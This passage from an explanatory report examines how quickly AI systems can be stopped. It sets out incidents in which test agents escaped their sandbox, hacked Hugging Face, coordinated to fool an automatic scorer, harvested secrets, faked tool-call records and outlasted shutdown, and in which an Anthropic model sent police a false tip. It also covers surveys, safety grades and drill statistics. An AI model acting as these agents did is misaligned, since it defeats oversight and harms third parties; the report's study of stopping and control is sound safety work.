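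Authority to stop the system was also simpler in these cases. Knight and Citigroup ran their own trading systems, and Transocean's crew operated the blowout preventer, although BP was in charge of the well. With AI, one company may develop the model, another may host it and a third may use it in an agent, so the people who notice a problem may not be able to stop the system. ESMA addresses a similar problem in trading by expecting a firm that uses a supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. A hospital could ask for the same right in its contract for an AI service, then check that it can suspend the service itself.

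Stopping a software agent is easier to test than closing a blowout preventer. Closing the preventer's blades at high pressure can wear them out, which discourages frequent tests, whereas a company can stop and restart an agent many times at little expense. But trading firms have outside help that many AI operators lack. An exchange sees every order that reaches it and can cut off a member, and in 2021 an exchange noticed Citigroup's runaway order. The payments agent's bank could play a similar role, but an agent that works only on a company's own files has no outsider watching it.

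These differences mostly make AI systems harder to stop. Knight, Citigroup and Transocean had trouble stopping systems that did not resist, even with a fairly clear chain of command. If an AI company offers only a policy and a certificate, its customers have little reason to expect it to do better.

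## What do real AI incidents show about stopping?

Unlike Knight's trading program, AI agents can share discoveries and leave stolen keys for other agents to use. The best-documented attempt to stop such agents was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited this incident.

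OpenAI was measuring how well two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could hack software. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

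Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access; an internal team sees signs of it at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents overload a shared service |
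| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the research model |

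OpenAI began stopping the runs 54 days after the first unintended internet access, 8 days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and 5 hours and 34 minutes after the last alert. All three are accurate, but a company asked how quickly it can stop its systems would prefer to give the shortest. The full time to stop, including confirmation, was at least 64 days, because OpenAI was still finding versions of the model on 29 July.

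The longer figures come from counting several episodes as one. OpenAI has no evidence connecting its agents' activity on Hugging Face's site in May to the July break-in. But the research model was in training during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of communicating this way. Stopping the behavior in May might therefore have changed how the model behaved in July.

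The 54 days consist of 40 before OpenAI opened an incident, 2 while it dealt with the incident, and 12 after evaluations resumed.

### Forty days with warnings

Detection worked at least partly by late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules. But the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the delay therefore occurred at the decision stage, because the warning did not lead the people with authority to act.

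The alert on 27 June came closer to causing a stop. Responders investigated it, traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Unlike Target's security team, they had opened the alert and largely understood it. They may have thought the activity looked normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. A rule set in advance could have helped, such as ending the run of any agent that probes machines outside its assigned task. Citigroup's automatic blocks worked on the same principle.

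On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, with the earliest restarted runs in METR's records beginning at about 21:00. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI had therefore stopped the activity only temporarily. Its staff had blocked the routes they knew about, but the agents found another. A few closely watched runs might have exposed the problem before OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. A system that is switched off will pass almost any check, so confirming that a stop has worked requires checking the system after it restarts as well as at shutdown.

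### Twelve days without an alarm

For most of the next 12 days, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. It already had software that monitored models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. That software covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. An accurate description of OpenAI's monitoring program could therefore have misled readers about the test where monitoring was most needed. Target's security assessment left a similar gap.

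OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until about a week after the break-in.

The alert on 19 July arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator control of a group of research machines and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's timeline does not show when somebody decided to stop the runs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those five and a half hours was spent making the decision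 and how much was spent carrying it out.

All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a Saturday or Sunday by UTC date. That may be chance, but a company that rehearses only on weekday mornings won't learn how quickly its staff respond at other times.

### Ten days to finish stopping

OpenAI had no single control that would stop everything the agents had started. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the hacking test from running.

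Ending an agent's run would not have removed any of these. Some of the agents active on 19 July used a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in storage. A stop that covered only the first model would not have stopped these agents.

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Staff kept looking, and on 29 July the company found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. The first report had therefore been wrong for six days, for much the same reason as in the payments example, where a second copy of the agent kept running unnoticed. OpenAI does not report any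 harm from the leftover version.

Confirmation is also harder when agents can tamper with the evidence. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 agent records it reviewed contained faked tool calls, in which an agent ran a different command from the one on record. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no agent that had successfully altered its records afterward, but could not rule this out. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on. An operator can reduce this risk by checking records that the agent can't reach, such as the bank's records of the payments agent.

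### The stop that came from outside

Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. Its detection software, which uses AI to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the break-in by connecting several signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they ran their first command on its servers.

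At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody has publicly explained why. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended them, but it did not examine the ends of the agents' records. Over the next day, the remaining agents copied private source code from Hugging Face. Stopping most of a group of agents is not enough if the rest can use the same credentials and notes.

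Hugging Face did not know who the agents belonged to, so it could only remove them from its own systems. Some kept running inside OpenAI. METR describes one that found an access token had expired, considered making another, and then waited. Agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. The exchange that noticed Citigroup's runaway order in 2021 was in a better position because it knew which firm was sending the order.

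A rehearsal might have shown Hugging Face that safety filters could stop it from using commercial AI models to analyze an attack. Its staff first tried such models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The break-in happened over a weekend, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower, though the company does not say so.

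### What the written plan lacked

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The additions it announced in August indicate what was missing or unclear:

- which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate, and how urgently;
- how a warning from a monitor or an employee reaches the right people;
- which security, safety and research teams must take part;
- who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, or approve a restart.

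All four mainly concern the decision stage, where documentation helps most. With a clear escalation rule, the late-May warning might have reached the response leaders. A named person with authority over restarts might have asked harder questions on 7 July. The incident is therefore compatible with written plans being useful. OpenAI had a plan whose title covered the problem, but it did not settle who should do what when agents misbehaved. An outsider who only checked that the plan existed would have learned little.

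OpenAI acknowledges failures in practice too, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and that it was changing both the plan and how it puts the plan into practice.

The incident is weaker evidence about outside certificates, which OpenAI's technical report does not mention. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, so an audit limited to those products could have been accurate and still given customers no information about the research systems where the agents escaped. Anyone relying on an AI developer's certificate should check whether it covers the systems used to train and test its models.

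### The new rules for pausing

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now notify security and research staff, and page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. A page triggers the 30-minute rule, under which staff must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. Making a pause the default probably matters more than the time limit. On 27 June, responders knew the alert reflected real activity but judged that the test could continue. Under the new rule, staff must pause the activity if a severe alert is real, even if they think the activity is harmless.

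OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity. Even if everyone meets both targets, an hour could pass before a pause. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the alert, at 13:03, would still have come 100 minutes before OpenAI's timeline records agents reading the 956 secrets. This assumes that staff would have treated the alert as severe and that the pause would have taken effect at once.

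OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page quickly. Another planned tool would let responders halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run using a given kind of agent, across the company. OpenAI probably lacked such a tool in July, when responders had to disable the test across the research environment while still investigating. Its list of changes includes automated checks on its security controls but no timed rehearsal of a shutdown.

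OpenAI closed a gap that clearly mattered by requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold while it tested its safeguards. OpenAI could evidently halt expensive research once senior people decided to do so.

### An estimate made with hindsight

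OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were often explicit, so a monitor that reads their text has a good chance of noticing. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent wrote that using a leaked token to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

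The estimate is still much weaker evidence than a test on new cases. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behavior involved. Testing the monitors on the same incident therefore doesn't show how well they would work on a new one. Similarly, if the owner of the payments agent added a rule against duplicate invoices on Monday, the rule would catch all of Friday's losses but might miss a later failure in which the agent pays real invoices to the wrong account.

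OpenAI also does not give the monitor's false alarm rate alongside the estimate. If a monitor read 200,000 runs a week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would receive 200 false alarms, more than one an hour, and each could take up to half an hour to rule out. They would soon face pressure to make the monitor less sensitive, and the less sensitive version might not have caught the agents in July.

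A page also has to lead to a decision, which the one on 27 June did not. To provide stronger evidence, OpenAI could ask people outside the monitoring team to plant unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior in ordinary runs. It could then publish the share the monitor caught, the number of false alarms, and the time until each run stopped.

### Questions from Congress

OpenAI replied on 31 August to a letter from members of Congress about the incident. U.S. Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient two days later, and set a deadline of 15 September for full answers. Several of the questions he listed as unanswered concern OpenAI's ability to stop its systems:

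- How many times have OpenAI's models gained unauthorized internet access during training or evaluation?
- How many times in the past year did a model in internal use act outside its permitted limits, and how many of those cases did OpenAI disclose to anyone?
- Did earlier tests include cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, as reported?
- How did OpenAI classify the models under its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and were the required safeguards in place before the test began?
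- Has OpenAI identified every unauthorized action, and how does it know?

The counts would help outsiders judge how typical the 54-day delay was. If OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits 300 times in a year and staff stopped 299 of them within minutes, the July failure was rare. If there were only three cases, the July failure looks much worse. The question about the Preparedness Framework bears most directly on conformance, because the answer would show whether OpenAI followed its own written policy when it mattered.

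METR's independent investigation could not settle these points. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and METR did not examine the company's response or verify its report. METR took no payment, but for the analysis it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working on OpenAI's behalf. The evidence for most of the delays therefore comes from OpenAI's own account. Many of the dates are embarrassing for the company, which is a reason to believe them, but outsiders can't tell what it missed or left out.

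### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It had run the tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A much larger search later brought the count to four cases, all in tests that Irregular had built.

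These were detection failures. Anthropic found the cases by searching old records after another company's incident prompted it to look. The models also did not have to break out of anything, so a strong barrier around the test would not have helped if somebody had left it open.

Another case shows the limits of any stop. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The two dates are 81 days apart, but they don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic discovered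 the tip and how much came after.

The agent only had to submit a form to send the tip, so even instant detection would have come too late to recall it. Stopping the agent would have prevented further false tips, but only a check before submission could have prevented the first. The same applies to the payments agent if a single payment is large enough to ruin the company.

Anthropic reported other unintended actions on real websites in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is blunt, but staff can apply it without first working out which agent is misbehaving. They can also confirm it fairly easily by trying to reach an outside website from the test machines. However, Anthropic can't test agents on the live web while the suspension lasts.

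For more targeted stops, Anthropic has built a *classifier*, a program that sorts an agent's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Under OpenAI's current rule, people receive the alert first and then have up to half an hour to decide. Anthropic's order is safer for a test run, where a false alarm does little harm, but it would be riskier for an agent that manages a hospital's equipment, because ending a task halfway could harm a patient.

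The classifier probably would not have caught the false police tip, because the agent was supposed to be using live web pages and could fill in a form without escaping from anything. An automatic stop can be very fast and still miss problems it was not designed to detect.

### Detection failed most often

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 May to 7 July | A team saw signs in late May; alert on 27 June | Warnings did not lead to a stop for 40 days | Service taken offline on 5 July | Agents back on the internet within hours of the restart |
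| OpenAI, 7 to 29 July | No alert that led to action until 19 July | Up to five and a half hours, including execution | Runs, accounts and stored messages removed over several days | One version still running after the all-clear |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | AI-assisted detection worked | About two days for detection, decision and execution together | Agents locked out | Machines rebuilt; agents still running at OpenAI |
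| Anthropic, tests with a partner | Found later in old records | No chance to decide in time | Not tested | Wider search found a further case |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Found too late to prevent it | No chance to decide in time | Tip sent in a single action | Police informed after 81 days |

Detection failed in three of these five cases: OpenAI's restarted evaluations, Anthropic's tests with its partner, and the false police tip. The longest delay came at the decision stage, where 40 days passed before OpenAI opened an incident. Confirmation failed twice at OpenAI. Execution caused the least trouble, but its conditions were also the easiest. OpenAI was ending test runs that no customer depended on, and its report describes no agent resisting the shutdown.

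This ranking could easily be wrong, because the known incidents are a selected sample. Unnoticed incidents go unreported, so the public record probably understates how often detection fails. The record also leaves out many successes, because an agent that somebody stops within a minute rarely makes the news. The two developers' experience may be a poor guide to an ordinary company whose agent pays invoices, since both were running tests and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers normally get.

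The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic's count rose from three to four after the company searched 481 million transcripts. The risk can't be calculated by dividing four by 481 million, because most transcripts probably come from tasks in which the model had no opportunity to attack anything, and the search may have missed some cases. A company that keeps no transcripts could truthfully report that it knows of no incidents. A hospital comparing AI suppliers should therefore ask how each one searched before counting a lack of reported incidents in its favor.

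## Do AI companies with better documents look better prepared to stop their systems?

The known AI incidents come from too few developers to show whether companies with better documents stop their systems faster. Surveys and published grades cover many more companies, but most record what a company has written or what its staff believe. Hardly any record what happened when somebody tried to stop a system.

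### What professionals believe about halting AI

ISACA, an international association for people who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy, surveyed more than 3,400 of them for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA (2026) reported in March that 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32 percent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. Among the 681 European respondents, whose answers ISACA (2026) also published separately, 59 percent did not know and 21 percent said they could do it within half an hour.

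These answers are beliefs, since ISACA did not ask anyone to halt a system and time it. An organization may be able to stop its AI even if the respondent, who could be a privacy officer, doesn't know how long that takes. But "don't know" is the right answer for someone who has never seen a timed stop, so the confident third of respondents may be mistaken.

In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), 32 percent of respondents expected to halt an AI system within an hour, but only 12 percent said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Even if all of the 12 percent were also among the 32 percent, five in eight of the confident respondents could not have based their confidence on regular tests of a documented process. Some of them may have stopped a system in a real incident, which would be a good reason for confidence, but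 the poll results don't show how many.

A later ISACA finding supports the same conclusion. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reported in September that 71 percent of organizations had not run AI incident response exercises. Such an exercise can be just a discussion, so probably well under 29 percent have practiced using the real off switch.

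The respondents came from ISACA's audience, and people who follow an audit association may work for organizations that take controls more seriously than most. That would make organizations in general look better prepared than they are. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it benefits from results that suggest a shortage of those skills.

### Whether a policy goes with a tested stop

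The poll also covered AI policies. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38 percent of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, 30 percent had a limited one and 25 percent had none. ISACA's published results do not compare the shutdown answers of organizations with and without a policy, so they don't show whether those with a policy are better prepared to stop their systems.

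The totals alone can't settle the matter. Out of every 1,000 respondents, about 380 had a comprehensive policy and 120 had a regularly tested shutdown process. The 120 could be distributed in very different ways:

| Possible split of 1,000 respondents | Tested process, with comprehensive policy | Tested process, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only organizations with a comprehensive policy test | 120 of 380 (32%) | 0 of 620 (0%) |
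| Testing is equally common in both groups | 46 of 380 (12%) | 74 of 620 (12%) |

If no supplier without a comprehensive policy had a tested process, a customer would learn a lot from hearing that a supplier had such a policy. The customer would learn nothing if tested processes were equally common among suppliers with and without one. ISACA could use answers it already holds to find out which case is closer to the truth.

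Even in the first case, 260 of the 380 respondents with a comprehensive AI policy, or 68 percent, did not report a regularly tested shutdown process. A comprehensive policy is therefore poor evidence of such a process, though it may be better evidence than having no policy.

Knowing that a large company has a policy is even less informative, because nearly all of them have one. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior executives and concluded that companies were deploying autonomous AI systems faster than their controls could keep up. In *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98 percent of the 202 respondents, all from U.S. public companies worth more than $1 billion, said their company had a formal AI governance policy. Yet 26 percent said they could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems. At least 24 percent therefore reported having a policy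 but lacking this ability, which is part of the detection stage of a stop. Only about four companies had no policy, too few to compare with the rest.

Executives at 47 percent of companies piloting or using AI agents also said they had at some point bypassed their own governance rules to meet a deployment deadline. A single bypass doesn't make a policy symbolic, but an outsider who reads the policy can't assume that staff followed it for any particular system.

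One of Neely's figures is more favorable to formal checks. Of the organizations that did formal assurance reviews of AI deployments, 92 percent found problems, and some of the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells assurance services, so it has an interest in that result. Still, a review of a particular system may plausibly find faults that a general policy would miss.

### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

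The largest AI developers publish enough about their safety practices for outsiders to grade them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

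The evidence is mostly what companies have published, along with news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. The experts also saw results from safety benchmarks, which measure how models respond to test questions. None of the 37 indicators measures how long a company takes to stop a system. The closest one, on internal monitoring and control, mainly covers whether a company has concrete plans and published methods for catching a misbehaving model. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

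The ranking is limited as evidence about any one company. OpenAI came second on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its agents had first gained unintended internet access eight days earlier, but OpenAI did not disclose this until after the July incident, so the experts had no way of knowing about it.

The grades also reflect many things besides the ability to stop a system. xAI explicitly promises in its framework to "fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. The framework still received a D, because the experts were judging how the company identifies, measures and manages risks in general. That is reasonable for a broad safety index, but a customer interested in shutdown would need to look at the details behind the grade.

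Those details have changed since METR counted the developers' commitments to halt in 2025. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Meta replaced its rule to stop development at the critical threshold with one that lets it continue with safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in an early version of its framework that it would pause work, later wrote that it might, and has since removed the commitment.

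These changes matter for the decision stage, since a company with no rule requiring it to stop a system will probably take longer to decide. They don't affect whether the off switch works, because a company can add or delete a promise in its framework without changing the system itself.

### What five companies answered about emergencies

The institute's survey comes closer to stop capability than its grades do. In one question, it asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place:

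- the ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year;
- the ability to restrict what a model can do, also tested in the past year;
- at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past year;
- a written response plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock;
- round-the-clock contacts with government agencies.

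In another question, it asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice.

| Company | Grade for safety framework | Framework in practice, by its own account | Emergency measures, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Substantially | "Other", with links to its policies |
| OpenAI | C+ | In progress | "Other", with a description of its tools and plans |
| Google DeepMind | C | Fully | No answer shown |
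| Meta | C− | Substantially | No answer shown |
| Z.ai | D− | No published framework | All five |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the worst framework grade of the five companies and is the only one that reported a live drill. Anthropic, which has the best grade, answered a question about tested abilities by linking to documents. Taken at face value, the answers would suggest that companies with better documents are less prepared to stop their systems.

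These answers don't show that Z.ai is better prepared than Anthropic to stop its systems, because nobody checked them. Z.ai only had to tick five boxes, and it gave no dates or times. Anthropic may well have run drills without mentioning them, since a company's lawyers may prefer linking to an existing policy over making a new factual claim. Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading models, the files needed to run a copy, so its rollback can cover only the copies on its own servers.

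OpenAI gave the most informative answer, because it described a real incident. It said it had used its rollback mechanism the previous year to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. This is good evidence that OpenAI can replace a model that many people are using. But OpenAI did not say in its answer how long the rollback took, and replacing a model is different from halting an agent, because the agent can carry on with its task using the older model.

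The 12-hour limit is also long. The payments agent that sends out $6,000 a minute would lose about $4.3 million in that time. A company could truthfully tick the first box and still be far too slow for many uses of AI.

### Why a second ranking would not help much

Guidelight graded AI companies' containment plans in August 2026, and five of those companies also appear in the AI Safety Index. Both rankings rely largely on public documents, so a company that publishes clear and detailed policies will tend to do well in both, whether or not its off switch works. Agreement between the rankings therefore doesn't confirm that the higher-ranked companies are better able to stop their systems.

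Disagreement would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that one group of graders had spotted a weakness or only that the two groups cared about different things. With only five companies, moving one company a few places can make two rankings look much more or much less alike.

### METR's look inside four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on evidence that the graders lacked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

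METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down". This is the most encouraging public judgment about stopping AI at the leading developers, and it rests on much better evidence than a policy.

Most of that evidence concerns the agents. METR tested them on several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. They could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but did much worse on tasks that required stealth, strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. The most advanced models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives monitors a chance to read it. METR therefore had good reason to think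 that the agents would lose a contest with a determined company. METR does not mention timing any company's shutdown in its summary of the evidence.

A high-priority effort also begins only after someone has noticed the agents and decided that they warrant one. METR's conclusion therefore covers execution and confirmation but assumes that detection and decision have already happened. Those two stages took the longest in the July 2026 incident. METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behavior, but that it varied in quality and that someone could disable or fool it. A company with weak monitoring could fail to notice a rogue deployment that it was fully able to shut down.

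METR wrote that rogue deployments would probably become much harder to remove within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Developers have released stronger models since March, so buyers can't assume the spring result describes current systems.

The report also can't show whether companies with better documents are better able to stop their systems, because METR did not rank the companies and tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. The companies could not veto the final report, but each could redact details about itself and could withdraw silently before approving the release of any of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusion. These terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but they also mean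 that outsiders can't tell which company had the weak monitoring.

The four participants are also the four highest-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index. Even if METR had published a score for each, the comparison would have left out every company with poor grades, and a link between documents and ability would be easiest to see with those companies included.

### The missing half of the comparison

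No public source yet compares companies' conformance scores with measured times for stopping their systems. Many scores are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, rates the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from established risk management standards. None of the twelve has published a stopping time that outsiders could compare with its score.

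The Future of Life Institute already asks companies whether they have held a live drill. In its next survey, it could begin to fill the gap by also asking when the last drill took place, how many minutes it took to stop the activity, and who checked that nothing was still running.

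## What would live drills show, and how many are needed?

A *live drill* is a rehearsal in which people operate the real stop mechanism on a running system, such as a surprise halt of a system customers are using. A company that says it has held a shutdown drill might mean this, or it might mean a discussion in a meeting room. Most companies will rarely face a real emergency, so live drills are the closest they can get to seeing an emergency stop. How much a drill proves depends on which stages of the stop it includes and how often the company has repeated it.

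### From the meeting room to the running system

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary incident. A facilitator might tell the team behind the payments agent that it is Friday evening and the agent is paying invoices twice. Within ten minutes, somebody will probably point out that only the finance director can order a shutdown and that she is often on a plane. The exercise takes only an afternoon and can uncover useful facts like this one. But the facilitator has told everyone that something is wrong, so the exercise doesn't test detection. And when an engineer answers "we'd switch it off", the exercise doesn't show whether the supervisor program would start the agent again.

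An engineer can also test one mechanism at a time. She might send the off command and check that the agent's process ends, or feed the monitor a duplicate payment and check that it sends an alert. A program can run these tests every night. They give strong evidence about that mechanism but little about how the parts work together. For example, the monitor could pass its test even if its alerts go to an engineer who has left the company.

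A full drill covers the whole stop, from the first sign of trouble to the check that nothing is still running. An announced drill lets staff prepare, so it is good training and a fair test of whether the stop can work at all. It is a poor test of detection, because an engineer who expects an alert at ten o'clock will be watching for it. An unannounced drill tests all four stages under ordinary conditions, when staff may be asleep or busy with something else.

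| Exercise | Detection | Decision | Execution | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | No | Who may decide, but not how fast | No | No |
| Test of one mechanism | If the mechanism is a monitor | No | If the mechanism is an off switch | Only if the engineer looks for other copies |
| Announced full drill | Weakly | Yes, with time to prepare | Yes | Yes |
| Unannounced full drill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

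Companies should still run the cheaper exercises first. Otherwise, a surprise drill may reveal only a basic gap that a cheaper exercise could have found, such as a finance director with no deputy.

### What a run of successful drills proves

Suppose a stop would fail on a fraction *p* of occasions. If the drills are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

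95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Drills in a row without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at one a quarter | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years | 10 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 15 years | 14 months |
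| 299 | 1% | 75 years | almost 6 years |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A company with ten clean drills may have a stop that fails one time in a thousand, but ten drills can't distinguish it from a stop that fails one time in five. A single failure raises the number of drills needed to support a 5 percent bound from 59 to 93.

Finding a serious fault takes far fewer drills than proving there isn't one. If a stop fails half the time, five drills have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails one time in five, ten drills have an 89 percent chance. A company that has never held a drill will therefore learn most from its first few. A supplier that claims its stop works 99 percent of the time needs hundreds of drill results to support that. Customers can reasonably ask how many it has.

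These numbers hold only if the company decided in advance what counts as a failure, such as taking longer than 30 minutes or leaving a copy running. Otherwise staff will be tempted to call a slow stop a success. One drill's result also must not depend on another's. Fifty-nine drills with the same engineer and scenario, at the same quiet time of the week, may provide little more evidence than one drill. And if engineers rebuild the agent, earlier drills are evidence about the old version.

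Automated tests can be run many times with little effort, but they give evidence only about the part they test. A company that has run 299 nightly tests of the off switch and 10 full drills, all successful, can claim a failure rate below about 1 percent for the switch under the tested conditions, but only below about 26 percent for the full stop.

### Faults that stay hidden between tests

An off switch can break without anyone noticing, because nobody is using it. Engineers in the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, have a standard way to calculate how much this matters for emergency devices. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the device every *T* years and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the device works. The chance that it has since failed then grows to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average over the whole interval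 is half of that:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If hidden failures occur once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 per year), yearly tests leave an average 5 percent chance that the stop mechanism won't work when needed, and monthly tests reduce that to 0.4 percent.

That holds only if the test reveals every possible failure. *Test coverage* is the share of possible failures that a given test would reveal. Suppose a yearly test reveals 60 percent of them, and the rest persist for ten years until someone rebuilds the device. The calculation then has two parts:

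(0.6 × 0.1 × 1)/2 + (0.4 × 0.1 × 10)/2 = 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23

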